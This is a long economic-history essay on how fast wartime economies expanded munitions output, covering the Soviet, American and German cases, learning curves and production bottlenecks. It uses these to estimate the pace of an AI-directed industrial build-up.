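Output was about 8,000 tons in 1941, 22,000 in 1942, 230,000 in 1943 and 760,000 in 1944. It doubled about every five and a half months over those three years, much faster than aircraft production, but from a tiny base. Nearly all the growth in tonnage came in 1943 and 1944, after the new plants had opened.

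Rubber makers had some advantages. Chemists already knew how to make the material, and the main companies agreed to share their patents in December 1941. Most plants made one standard type of rubber to a common recipe, which they did not have to keep changing to match an enemy's product. But rubber makers had nothing like the older aircraft factories, which could deliver in quantity while new plants were being built, so in 1942 the country relied mainly on its stockpile, scrap rubber and rationing.

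## The Soviet case: rapid conversion under invasion

Soviet factories produced about three times as many munitions in 1942 as in 1940. Over the same two years, national output fell by about a third, as the German army occupied much of the country's industry and farmland. German munitions output rose by just under half.

Germany had seemed better placed for a production race. Each country had about 14 or 15 million industrial workers on the eve of the war, but Harrison's preferred estimate is that a Soviet worker produced at most 40 per cent as much as a German one. The Soviet Union also needed nearly three-fifths of its workforce to feed itself, while Germany needed about a quarter. Soviet planners could therefore move few people from farms to factories without causing hunger.

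### Preparation before the invasion

The Soviet Union had been rearming for years before the invasion. Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, reports that defence took 8 per cent of national output in 1937 and 17 per cent in 1940. Munitions output grew about two and a half times in those three years. By 1940 specialised defence plants employed 1.6 million people, and hundreds of civilian factories were also making ammunition, tank parts or special steels. After the invasion, these plants and factories could expand production of goods they already made, while most American car companies in 1942 had to learn military production from the beginning.

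The government had also pushed its defence factories into mass production. According to Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, craft-trained engineers liked to keep improving approved designs. Each improvement stopped the production line, and parts from different factories might not fit together. In the mid-1930s the government imposed standard designs with interchangeable parts, despite the engineers' resistance.

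Between 1930 and 1940 Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft. The army lost many of these in the first months of the war and found others unusable. But Harrison doubts that workers could have learned mass production any other way.

The formal mobilization plans were less useful. Ministries, towns and workplaces all had them, but they assumed a short war that the Red Army would fight on enemy soil. Harrison calls many of them superficial or fanciful. He credits them mainly with making people expect a war, so that they started work without waiting for instructions.

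Planners had also put too many new defence plants in the west and south. Railways, power and suppliers were already there, so these plants could start production sooner, but they were close to the border.

### Moving the factories east

On the second day of the German invasion, in June 1941, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving it to the Urals. The next day he set up a committee to evacuate industry from the war zone. Nobody had planned for an evacuation. The main one lasted until the end of 1941, and a smaller one followed in the south in the summer of 1942.

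Histories put the number of enterprises moved in the second half of 1941 at either 1,523, which covers only large enterprises, or 2,593, which includes small ones. Neither count measures scale well, because a giant aircraft plant and a modest workshop each count once. *Stalinist Industrialisation and the Test of War* (Harrison, 1990) reports that the evacuation involved up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets, including most of the defence plants. Nearly half of the factories went to the Urals. The share of aircraft factories east of the Urals rose from 7 per cent in 1940 to 77 per cent in 1942.

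Some plants restarted quickly. A tractor works that left Kharkov in October 1941 was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Builders re-erected a Moscow steelworks in the Urals in 75 days. A tank plant at Chelyabinsk needed a heavy press to stamp turret parts. In peacetime, engineers would have allowed four to six months to install it, but workers slept beside the job and had it running within two weeks.

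Comparing these times with the 31 months that a new American aircraft plant needed would overstate the Soviet builders' speed. An evacuated factory brought its machines and a proven design with it, so it could skip most of the tooling stage, which took American companies about a year. The famous cases were also the fast ones, and some factories that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

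### The fall in output and the recovery

Harrison's figures for average monthly output show that arms production rose steeply at first, fell in the last months of 1941, and then rose again.

| Monthly output | Jan–Jun 1941 | Jul–Sep 1941 | Oct–Dec 1941 | Jan–Mar 1942 | Oct–Dec 1942 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 993 | 2,200 | 1,059 | 1,247 | 2,768 | 3,354 |
| Heavy and medium tanks | 315 | 477 | 384 | 715 | 1,688 | 1,819 |
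| Guns | 1,634 | 4,605 | 5,644 | 7,990 | 12,037 | 10,199 |
| Shells and bombs (millions) | 4.6 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

The jump in the summer of 1941 came from spare capacity in the defence plants, longer working hours and civilian factories that had made munitions before. It took almost no lead time, because the plants already existed.

Output then fell, partly because so many plants were on trains or half assembled. The civilian economy was also failing to supply the plants still working. By the end of 1941 total industrial production was about half its prewar level, and factories had almost stopped making ball bearings and electrical cable. The railways were loading a third as many wagons as before the war. In December aircraft makers delivered two-fifths of their target, and engine makers delivered a quarter of theirs.

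Aircraft output rose 2.6-fold between the last quarter of 1941 and the last quarter of 1942, a doubling time of under nine months. But much of this growth came from plants resuming interrupted work. From the previous peak in the summer of 1941, output rose only 26 per cent in fifteen months, a doubling time of nearly four years. Recovery from a disruption does not show how fast an economy can expand. Gun output is better evidence of expansion, since it never fell in 1941 and more than doubled over the following year.

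### Correcting the official index

The Soviet government's own index, first published in 1965, put munitions output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level. That figure was hard to believe because, by official counts, Soviet factories built four times as many military aircraft in 1944 as in 1940 and more than ten times as many armoured vehicles.

In *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944*, an early version of his 1990 article, Harrison (1989) compared the index with the defence ministry's spending on munitions. From 1941 the two moved almost exactly together. He concluded that the index measured spending at current prices, which had fallen. A T-34 tank cost 269,500 roubles in 1941 and 135,000 in 1944. Costs fell as factories moved to long production runs, and in 1942 officials also cut the large profit margins they had found in arms contracts.

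A rough correction takes one step. Spending in 1944 was 3.03 times its 1940 level, and prices were 69 per cent of their 1941 level. If prices barely changed between 1940 and 1941, as Harrison assumes, the volume of munitions grew by a factor of

3.03 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 4.4

This is an upper limit on the growth of Soviet production, because the spending included imported weapons and left out naval munitions, whose output fell.

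Harrison then built a new index from fifteen series of weapons counts and one series for naval spending. He found that output grew 4.35-fold between 1940 and 1944 when valued at 1941 prices, and 4.0-fold when valued at 1944 prices.

| Period | Output multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–44, official index | 2.5 | 36 months |
| 1940–44, Harrison's index | 4.0 to 4.35 | 23 to 24 months |
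| 1940–42, Harrison's index | 2.9 to 3.2 | 14 to 16 months |
| 1941–42, Harrison's index | 1.9 to 2.0 | 12 to 13 months |
| 1942–44, Harrison's index | 1.4 | 53 months |

The correction shortens the doubling time by a year. Even so, Soviet output doubled about every 25 months from 1941 to 1944, roughly half the American pace, because it was much closer to its ceiling when the period began.

Growth varied widely between weapons. Measured at 1941 prices, output of armoured vehicles rose almost 18-fold between 1940 and 1944, ammunition ninefold, guns between six- and sevenfold, and aircraft about threefold. Aircraft output, which grew so quickly in the United States, doubled only every 29 months in the Soviet Union.

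The new index has weak points. Harrison had to estimate 24 of its 80 wartime observations, and a single series represents all ammunition. He also did not adjust for improvements in quality, so true growth was probably higher. The Soviet historian Boris Sokolov objected that the weapons counts must be inflated, because they imply that the Red Army lost two or three times as much equipment as the Germans. Harrison finds such losses believable. He also points out that military inspectors worked inside the defence plants, and that managers openly reported missing their targets in 1941, which they would have had little reason to do if they were inventing output to protect themselves.

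### What the rest of the economy gave up

Harrison reconstructed the Soviet accounts for the war years from published and archival records. In the table below, the figures for total industrial output are his estimates of employment multiplied by his estimates of output per worker. The munitions index uses 1941 prices and ends in 1944.

| Soviet economy | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
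| Munitions output (1940 = 100) | 100 | 159 | 317 | 393 | 435 | no figure |
| All industrial output (1940 = 100) | 100 | 99 | 89 | 102 | 113 | 96 |
| Defence-industry workers (millions) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Civilian-industry workers (millions) | 12.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Farm workers (millions) | 49.3 | 36.9 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 36.1 |
| Armed forces (millions) | 5.0 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

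Total industrial output was lower in 1942 than in 1940, so the tripling of munitions output came entirely from diverting resources away from other industrial goods. Output of basic materials and power was between a third and a half of its prewar level. The defence industry's share of rolled steel rose from 13 to 49 per cent, and its share of fuel and power from 19 to 75 per cent.

Farming suffered even more. In 1942 and 1943 farm output was about a third of its 1940 level, while the population under Soviet control was about two-thirds of what it had been, so output per person had halved. The army took men, horses and machinery, and on one collective farm near Moscow teams of eight or ten women pulled the ploughs.

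The state fed soldiers and munitions workers first. It took 38 per cent of the grain harvest in 1940 and 47 per cent in 1942, and its share of meat rose from 43 to 68 per cent. In the First World War Russian peasants had kept their grain when the towns had nothing to sell them, and hunger in the cities helped to bring down the government. Collective farms, which Stalin had created by force at the cost of millions of lives, gave the state first claim on the harvest. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, argues that this prevented famine in the cities, except in besieged Leningrad, but that without collectivization the country would have had more food to begin with.

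### Forced labour and compulsion

The government lengthened the working day, cut holidays and made overtime compulsory. A decree of December 1941 put defence workers under something close to military discipline. Tribunals tried about 200,000 people a year for leaving their jobs without permission, and those convicted could spend several years in prison or a labour camp.

Defence ministries took on 853,000 workers in 1942. A third were civilians conscripted for work, and 15 per cent were military conscripts, usually men unfit for combat. Training schools supplied about a fifth. Only 8 per cent were prisoners, because most forced labourers worked in mining, logging and construction. About one in five prisoners in the labour camps died that year.

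Harrison thinks compulsion had a limited effect on output. Its main value, in his view, was to convince people that nobody could stand aside while others made the sacrifices. Productivity trends support his doubts about compulsion, since output per worker rose sharply in defence plants but fell in coal mining, although both workforces faced harsh controls. Coal mining also became less productive in Britain, Germany and Japan.

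### How close the economy came to failing

By 1942 the Soviet Union was devoting more than 60 per cent of national output to the war. Output had fallen since 1940 by a third according to Harrison's later work, or by at least two-fifths according to his 1994 estimate. Total consumption had fallen by half or more, and in 1943 consumption per person was still about 40 per cent below its prewar level. Investment in 1942 did not cover wear and tear, so the stock of buildings and machines was shrinking.

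The Soviet army was losing 9,000 soldiers a day, dead or captured, while hunger and hardship were killing at least 2,000 civilians a day behind Soviet lines. Harrison judges that the war effort could have lasted only a few more months under these conditions. Defence plants would have run out of metal, power or adequately fed workers, however many machines they had.

In *The USSR and Total War*, Harrison finds it surprising that the Soviet economy survived, because other relatively poor countries that came under serious attack in the two world wars lost, either at once or after their economies collapsed. The Soviet economy stabilised after victory at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43 ended the loss of territory and more Allied aid arrived. In 1943 and 1944, civilian branches grew again alongside defence.

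### How much Allied aid mattered

Soviet and Western accounts differ on how much Allied aid contributed. Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of Soviet planning, wrote soon after the war that Allied deliveries had equalled only about 4 per cent of Soviet industrial output. Harrison estimates that aid added about 5 per cent to the resources available to the whole economy in 1942 and about 10 per cent in both 1943 and 1944. Some of the difference arises because Voznesensky averaged over the war and compared aid with industry alone, which hides the increase after 1942 and the importance of food.

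An average share is also a poor measure of what the aid made possible. The Red Army fought mostly with Soviet weapons, but it depended on imported lorries, radios, fuel, rations and a million miles of American telephone cable. The Soviet motor industry had largely switched to making weapons in 1941, and most of the army's new vehicles later came from abroad. Even 5 per cent was valuable in 1942, when the country had nothing left to cut.

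Allied aid cannot explain the speed of the conversion, because Soviet munitions output had already reached 73 per cent of its 1944 peak in 1942, before most of the aid arrived. Aid did more to keep the economy going afterwards. The growth to 1942 can therefore help estimate how fast one country can convert on its own, but it does not show that the country could have kept up that level of output without help.

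### Why Germany was slower

In 1942 Soviet factories built 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns to Germany's 6,200, and 21,700 combat aircraft to Germany's 11,600. Harrison explains the gap by ruling out other causes. Germany had the more productive industry. Both countries had invested heavily in armaments before the war and had incomplete mobilization plans. The remaining difference was in how they made weapons.

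At the start of 1944, German factories were making 42 types of aircraft and 26 types of artillery, while Soviet factories were making 18 and 5. The German armed forces wanted specialised weapons and frequent improvements, and their suppliers had a strong craft tradition. Soviet commanders accepted fewer types and slower improvement to get more weapons.

The result was long production runs. Soviet plants built about 143,000 aircraft between 1941 and 1945, and eight of the 34 factories made 77 per cent of them. One factory built 15,099 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. But standardisation was uneven, and the average run outside the eight largest was about 900 aircraft.

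Changes in output per worker fit this explanation. Output per worker in Soviet engineering had more than doubled by 1942, while in German munitions it was still no higher than in 1939. German output rose quickly later, under the armaments minister Albert Speer.

Ruling out other causes is fairly weak proof, since it depends on having thought of them all, and Harrison concedes that the evidence is very imperfect. Counts of tanks and aircraft also exaggerate the Soviet lead, because Germany was building hundreds of submarines. His 1989 figures for all munitions imply that the two countries produced about the same total from 1941 to 1944, while his 1994 estimate gives the Soviet Union a lead of five to three.

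Munitions output grew by almost the same factor in the Soviet Union and Germany between 1938 and 1944 (6.7-fold and 6.3-fold), but the Soviet Union expanded earlier. It did most of its wartime expansion by 1942, when the outcome on the eastern front was still in doubt, while Germany did much of its own in 1943 and 1944.

### Conversion without slack

The Soviet Union lacked the pool of unemployed workers that helped the American build-up. It could raise output mainly through longer hours and better use of existing plant, since output per hour in industry had fallen by nearly a fifth between 1939 and 1941. If defence rose from about 17 per cent of national output in 1940 to 60 per cent in 1942, while total output fell by a third, then real defence output more than doubled and all other output fell by about two-thirds. By comparison, American non-war output fell by a fifth.

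The Soviet record is therefore the closer guide to an AI-directed build-up that starts at full employment. It suggests that a government with emergency powers could double output in a priority sector in about a year if the sector was already large and had working designs. People accepted the sacrifices this required only because the country had been invaded. Growth after 1942 was far slower, at a pace that would take more than four years to double output, partly because the government had to return resources to the civilian economy to keep the arms factories supplied.

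## Separating the sources of wartime growth

Soviet planners tripled munitions output by taking resources from the rest of the economy. The United States did some of this too, but it also had idle workers to hire and the means to build new factories. A forecaster has to separate these sources of growth because some of them run out.

The War Production Board's estimates allow a rough split of the growth in American war output from 1941 to 1944 between diversion from other production and growth in total output. If total output in 1941 is set at 100 units, war output was 9 units and other production was 91. By 1944 the total was 122, with war output at 49 and other production at 73. Of the 40-unit increase in war output, 18 units, or a little under half, came from cuts in other production, and 22 came from growth in the total. But the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that total output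 grew by 50 per cent. If that is right, and war output took the same share of the larger 1944 total, other production hardly fell.

### Idle workers and civilian production

American unemployment fell from 14.6 per cent in 1940 to 9.9 per cent in 1941 and 1.2 per cent in 1944, according to Shmoop's *World War II*, a study guide. Economists dispute the early figures, partly because people on government relief projects were counted as unemployed. In *Learning by Necessity*, a study of wartime aircraft plants, Ilzetzki (2023) writes that the economy was clearly close to full employment by the time of Pearl Harbor.

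Slack played a limited role even on the higher unemployment figures. If the labour force had stayed the same size, cutting unemployment from 14.6 to 1.2 per cent would have put 16 per cent more people in work, while GDP nearly doubled between 1939 and 1944. But those workers could produce more than their numbers suggest. *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field 2026) argues that American productivity improved so much in the 1930s that the economy could have produced far more in 1941 than in 1929. Weak demand had hidden much of that improvement.

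The armed forces also grew by more than 10 million people after 1941, more than the number unemployed in 1940. War factories therefore had to recruit from civilian industry and from people who had not been looking for work. In the main aircraft plants, women made up about 5 per cent of the workforce in January 1942. By August 1944 they made up 40 per cent in airframe plants and about 30 per cent in engine and propeller plants.

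Closing civilian production released materials as well as people. According to *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential* (Field 2017), car makers used 18 per cent of the country's steel, 34 per cent of its lead and 80 per cent of its rubber in 1939. The government also stopped production of refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, and banned the manufacture of television sets from April 1942.

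In an AI-directed build-up, how many resources could be diverted from other industries would depend on whether a government was willing to close car plants, or whether robot makers could outbid car makers for steel and motors.

### How much of the growth in aircraft was added labour

Employment at the main airframe contractors rose 16-fold, from 59,000 in January 1940 to 936,000 in November 1943 (Levenson 1944, *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry*). Airframe output by weight rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, so output per worker rose about 2.8-fold (45 ÷ 16). The average working week lengthened from 40.6 to 46.6 hours, a factor of 1.15, so output per hour rose about 2.5-fold.

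This calculation exaggerates the contribution of labour because its dates don't match. The employment figures compare a very low month with the peak month, while the output figures compare whole years. Employment had already more than doubled by the end of 1940, and it was falling throughout 1944.

Levenson also gives monthly figures for both output and workers from January 1941, including an estimate for subcontractors, so the two can be matched properly. The table below shows both versions and converts each factor into doublings, which can be added together.

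| | 1940 to 1943–44, mismatched dates | Doublings | January 1941 to May 1944 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output by weight | 45-fold | 5.5 | 30-fold | 4.9 |
| Workers | 16-fold | 4.0 | 6.6-fold | 2.7 |
| Weekly hours | 1.15-fold | 0.2 | 1.05-fold | 0.1 |
| Output per hour | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 4.4-fold | 2.1 |

Added workers account for 73 per cent of the doublings in the first version and 55 per cent in the second. Longer hours contributed very little in either. *The Production Record* concludes that new production techniques mattered more than any other factor, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The conclusion is more plausible if some of the hiring also counts as an effect of the new techniques. Assembly lines divided the work into simple tasks, and without them the industry probably could not have trained so many inexperienced people in time.

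Output per hour also includes the effect of new plant. Economists try to remove this effect by calculating total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A common version gives labour a weight of 0.7 and capital a weight of 0.3, roughly their shares of income:

productivity multiple = output multiple ÷ (labour multiple^0.7 × capital multiple^0.3)

*The Production Record* estimates that floor space grew perhaps twelvefold between 1940 and 1944. Measuring capital by floor space, and using the mismatched figures for labour and output, gives a 2.8-fold rise in productivity. But floor space leaves out machinery, on which the government spent more than on buildings. If capital grew 30-fold instead, the productivity gain would be 2.1-fold.

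Measuring output by weight may overstate these gains, because a heavy bomber needs fewer hours per pound than a small trainer. The industry employed 160 people for each aircraft it completed in January 1941 and 119 in May 1944, a fall of only a quarter, while the average aircraft became more than three times as heavy. Figures for individual models avoid this problem because the product stayed broadly the same, and they still show large productivity gains. Between January 1943 and January 1944, the labour needed for one airframe fell by 28 per cent for the B-25 bomber at Inglewood and by 59 per cent for the P-47 fighter at Farmingdale.

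Productivity gains were uneven over time. Output per worker doubled between early 1941 and the summer of 1942, then stalled until the following spring. In the second half of 1942, airframe contractors were adding 43,000 people a month, many of them inexperienced. Between November 1943 and May 1944, by contrast, output rose by 24 per cent while the workforce shrank by 10 per cent.

If the aircraft industry had hired no one after January 1941 but had still achieved the same gain in output per worker, its output would have doubled every 18 months instead of every 8. Even an 18-month doubling is probably too fast, since much of the gain in output per worker depended on new plant and on experience from high-volume production. An AI-directed build-up with human labour would need a similar supply of recruits to match the wartime rate. One that used robots would first have to make them, but it could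 keep adding more after the supply of people had run out.

### Wright's law

Manufacturers have long known that the first units of a complicated product take the most work. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright put this into a formula, now known as Wright's law or the learning curve:

hours for the nth unit = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the number of hours needed for the first unit and b measures how fast the hours fall. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the hours by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts them by 20 per cent. If the first robot took 1,000 hours to build, the second would take 800, the fourth 640, the eighth 512 and the thousandth about 108.

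Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, fits the formula to Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle. The first five aircraft of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. The best-fitting value of b is 0.472, which means that the hours per aircraft fell by 27.9 per cent with each doubling.

Learning makes growth in the workforce go further. If the workforce and output both grow exponentially, cumulative output grows at the same rate as output, and

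growth rate of output = growth rate of labour ÷ (1 − b)

With b at 0.32, output grows about 1.5 times as fast as the workforce, so a workforce that doubled every twelve months would double its output about every eight months. An AI-run factory might learn more from each unit, which would raise b. But learning slows when the workforce stops growing. A factory that has made 1,000 robots and makes 100 a month needs close to ten months to double its cumulative output, and much longer to double it again.

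A good fit to the formula doesn't prove that experience caused the gains. At Boeing, cumulative output rose along with monthly output, and a plant that makes more each month can divide the work more finely and make better use of its tooling. Mishina's figures also suggest that experience was not the whole explanation. Boeing began converting the plant to the B-29 in April 1944, and by December the hours per B-17 had risen to 21,357, even though cumulative output was still growing. Staff changes or a slower production line, neither of which Wright's law includes, could explain the reversal.

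### What the Liberty ships can prove

The best-known learning curve of the war is that of the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship welded from prefabricated sections. American yards built 2,710 of them. The first took 244 days from keel laying to delivery, and within two years the average had fallen to about six weeks. In November 1942 a California yard launched one less than five days after laying the keel, although its workers had prepared large sections in advance.

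Shipyards grew mainly by hiring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) reports that the shipbuilding workforce rose from 63,000 in January 1935 to 1,722,000 in December 1943. It also credits mass production with cutting the hours needed to build each vessel. Economists later treated that reduction as a classic case of learning from experience.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used National Archives records of the yards' investment and found that the estimated rate of learning depended on whether the calculation included this capital. Suppose a yard installs larger cranes after its fiftieth ship and hours per ship fall. A researcher who leaves out the cranes would attribute the fall to experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) review this research in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* and take Thompson's results to mean that extra capital produced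 most of the gain in labour productivity.

Thompson also found that some of the measured gain came from lower quality. Some Liberty ships developed cracks in their welded hulls, and a few broke in two. The hours counted for building a ship don't include those later spent repairing it, or replacing it if it sank.

For a forecast about AI, the difference between learning and capital affects both cost and timing. Producers gain experience as they work, but cranes and machine tools have to come from other factories, which may be busy, and someone has to pay for them before they save any labour.

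### Experience or the passage of time

Another reason to distrust learning curves in peacetime is that people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs may cause high output rather than result from it. Adding a time trend to account for general technical progress rarely helps, because cumulative output usually rises so smoothly that researchers can't statistically separate its effect from that of time.

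Lafond and colleagues use the war as a natural experiment. The armed forces ordered what they needed for battle and cared much less about price. Orders for many products also rose steeply and then fell, so experience and time were less closely correlated. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but hours per vehicle kept falling.

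The study assumes that unit cost depends on both cumulative output Z and time t:

unit cost = constant × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

The first term after the constant represents experience with the product. The second represents improvements that come at a steady rate regardless of how much of the product a factory makes, such as better machine tools or knowledge from other industries. Lafond and colleagues estimated both effects in three datasets. The fall per doubling in the table is calculated from their estimates of b.

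| Data | Average fall per month | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by army branch | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. The average obscures a large difference between the first row and the other two. Labour hours in aircraft, ships and vehicles fell about eight times as fast as the costs of munitions in general, partly because aircraft makers improved unusually fast and partly because labour hours leave out the machinery that replaced labour. A forecaster who applied a 20 per cent learning rate from the aircraft industry to the total cost of a typical product would greatly overestimate how much that cost would fall.

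Some of these estimates are fragile. When the researchers gave each army branch its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margin of error was wide. They also had to estimate how much of each product factories had made before the war. The result for labour hours was much more robust, but it doesn't show how experience reduced the hours, since research and investment may have grown along with production.

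If half of a cost reduction comes with the passage of time, doubling the rate of production speeds up only the other half. But the rate of progress over time also depended on wartime conditions. It may have been faster than usual because so many engineers were working on the same problems, and the rate in an economy full of AI researchers could differ from the wartime rate even more.

### Plants at the limit of their capacity

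Ilzetzki studies the same question within the aircraft industry, using monthly reports from 61 plants that made 83 models. Officials gave orders to the plants they expected to deliver, so he had to account for the possibility that a plant had large orders because it was productive.

His solution is to use changes in demand that came from military strategy. For a fighter plant, he measures demand by the number of fighters all other plants produced in the same month. When commanders decided they needed more fighters and fewer bombers, that number rose for reasons unrelated to any one plant's efficiency. He finds that a 1 per cent increase in demand raised total factor productivity in the average plant by about a third of 1 per cent, after allowing for more intensive use of equipment.

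Plants that had been using their capacity heavily early in the war saw 60 to 100 per cent more productivity growth in the year after a rise in demand than plants with capacity to spare. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant already running three shifts can't meet new orders by adding a shift, so its managers have to find a better way to make the product.

Busy plants moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity sent out no more work than before. Busy plants also limited absences better, and some evidence from newspapers and company reports suggests that they were quicker to replace hand-building with production lines.

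Comparisons between plants can't show how much productivity grew in the industry as a whole. A plant with urgent orders may have received scarce parts first, leaving another plant waiting. Moving work to suppliers also helps only if they have spare capacity. Still, the results are encouraging if an AI-directed build-up starts at full employment, because they suggest that capacity shortages can lead to better methods as well as delays.

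### Falling productivity across manufacturing

Field (2025) argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that success in aircraft plants did not carry over to manufacturing as a whole. He estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by about 3 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941.

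The calculation uses the same weights as the aircraft example, but with annual growth rates. Output grew by 1.98 per cent a year, labour by 1.94 per cent and capital by 6.75 per cent:

1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) ≈ −1.40

The result depends heavily on the estimate of manufacturers' capital. Field's 2018 estimate was a fall of only 0.55 per cent a year, because it left out government-owned factories. Those factories equalled 8 per cent of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50 per cent in 1944. Including them makes sense, since they had to be built, but some were specialised war plants of little use in 1948. *Guns and Ice Cream* points out that civilian output could not have risen by a third in 1946 unless companies had put much of the wartime plant to civilian use.

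In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) compares those two years because factories were mostly making civilian goods in both. This is a sensible way to test whether the war had lasting benefits, but a forecaster wants to know what happened during the build-up. Field estimates that productivity fell by 3.7 per cent a year between 1941 and 1944, which would have made it about a tenth lower at the height of production than in 1941.

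The wartime estimate is less certain because munitions, which had no market price, made up about 40 per cent of manufacturing output in 1944. Field uses bombers to illustrate the problem. B-24s and B-29s both became cheaper as factories made more of them, but on average a B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, switching to the B-29 did not lower productivity. If it was worth only two, each unit of bombing capacity became 50 per cent more expensive, even though the cost of both models had fallen.

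Official statistics can't separate the sources of wartime growth. Government economists assumed during the war that munitions prices were flat. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's production index was estimated from hours worked, which statisticians had adjusted upward for assumed productivity gains. Productivity estimates based on the index would therefore largely reflect those assumed gains.

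Other evidence supports Field's view that large changes in production are disruptive. From 1942 manufacturers faced shortages, hoarded materials and had to stop and restart their production lines. A 1946 government study found that labour productivity in American manufacturing had been lower in 1919 than in 1914. Later research on the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups found that manufacturing productivity suffered in the first years of each.

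The economist Robert Gordon disagrees with Field. He argues that companies learned to produce more efficiently under the pressure of war and kept what they had learned, because people don't forget technical progress. Field accepts that the gains in aircraft and ship production were real, but replies that most of the knowledge concerned particular products that factories stopped making when the war ended.

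### How both can be true

Suppose 100 people make cars and each produces one unit of output a year. The government moves 40 of them to bombers. At first they produce only 0.4 units each, so total output falls to 76. With practice they double their output to 0.8 units each, and the total recovers to 92. A study of the bomber plant alone would report a 100 per cent gain, even though total output is 8 per cent lower than before the conversion. If shortages also cut the remaining car workers' output by 5 per cent, the total loss would be 11 per cent.

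The two sets of findings also use different measures. Learning curves usually track labour hours per unit, which fall when a company buys better machines, while total factor productivity also counts the machines as an input. Field finds that labour productivity in manufacturing barely changed between 1941 and 1948, so the fall in total factor productivity reflects the large amount of capital manufacturers had added.

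A rapid switch to making robots would have both effects. Engineers and workers from car plants would probably be slow at first and then improve quickly, and the learning curve for a successful robot could be as steep as the B-17's. Meanwhile, their former employers would lose experienced people, and suppliers would have to abandon products they knew how to make. A forecast for total industrial output should therefore start with a loss, even though a forecast for one robot model can reasonably include the steep early gains. The loss will be larger if designs change so often that workers keep having to learn new ones.

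## Finding the bottlenecks and judging what coordination was worth

In the summer and autumn of 1942, American manufacturers had to stop scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, most of them briefly, because materials had not arrived. But some shipyards held steel they could not use for another eighteen months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. A planner who knew what was in every yard would have sent the steel elsewhere.

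Anyone who expects production directed by AI to grow faster than it did in wartime is assuming that mistakes like this wasted a lot of time. The lost time is hard to measure, partly because removing one shortage often exposed another.

### How the bottleneck moved

Until early 1942, factories and machine tools limited American munitions output. Metals and workers were still fairly plentiful, but new plants took too long to build and equip. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime government, dates the change to between spring and autumn 1942, when the slack in most of the economy disappeared. The programmes for ships, aircraft, tanks and Lend-Lease then began to compete for the same steel, copper and aluminium.

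That winter, components became scarcer than metals in many programmes. A shipyard might have enough steel but too few valves or motors to finish its ships. Builders of synthetic rubber plants and aviation-fuel refineries needed many of the same parts. Roosevelt's administration had put William Jeffers in charge of all rubber production, and he pressed his claims hard. According to Time, he got 43.6 per cent of what he wanted.

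| Period | Main bottleneck | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1940 to spring 1942 | Factories and machine tools | New combat-aircraft plants had delivered nothing by Pearl Harbor |
| Summer 1942 to early 1943 | Steel, copper and aluminium | Production lines stopped for lack of materials |
| Winter 1942–43 to late 1943 | Valves, motors, turbines and other components | Officials began to schedule deliveries of individual parts |
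| From 1943 | Workers, especially skilled ones | Plants competed for recruits with each other and with the armed forces |

The dates are approximate, since industries reached their limits at different times. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October 1943 and steel in March 1944, and each then declined because orders fell. By 1944 shipbuilders were turning to faster vessels, and engines and skilled labour limited their output more than steel did.

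Shifting bottlenecks limit what better coordination can achieve, because once one shortage is fixed, another holds back output. A shipyard with steel for ten ships, engines for eleven and workers for twelve can finish ten. Doubling its steel would let it finish only one more, because it would then run out of engines.

### Why priority ratings failed

The government first tried to direct materials with priority ratings. Officials gave each contract a letter from A to C and a number from 1 to 10, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated orders first. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the system broke down. An official who rated a contract A-1 could not be blamed if it ran late, so officials rated nearly everything A-1. Prime contractors, the firms that dealt directly with the government, could rate their own orders to suppliers, and they did the same.

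In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Later they added even higher ratings, but a manufacturer with more top-rated orders than it could fill still had to take them in order of arrival. So the Navy might receive electrical equipment for a ship that was a year from launch while the Army waited for parts it needed immediately.

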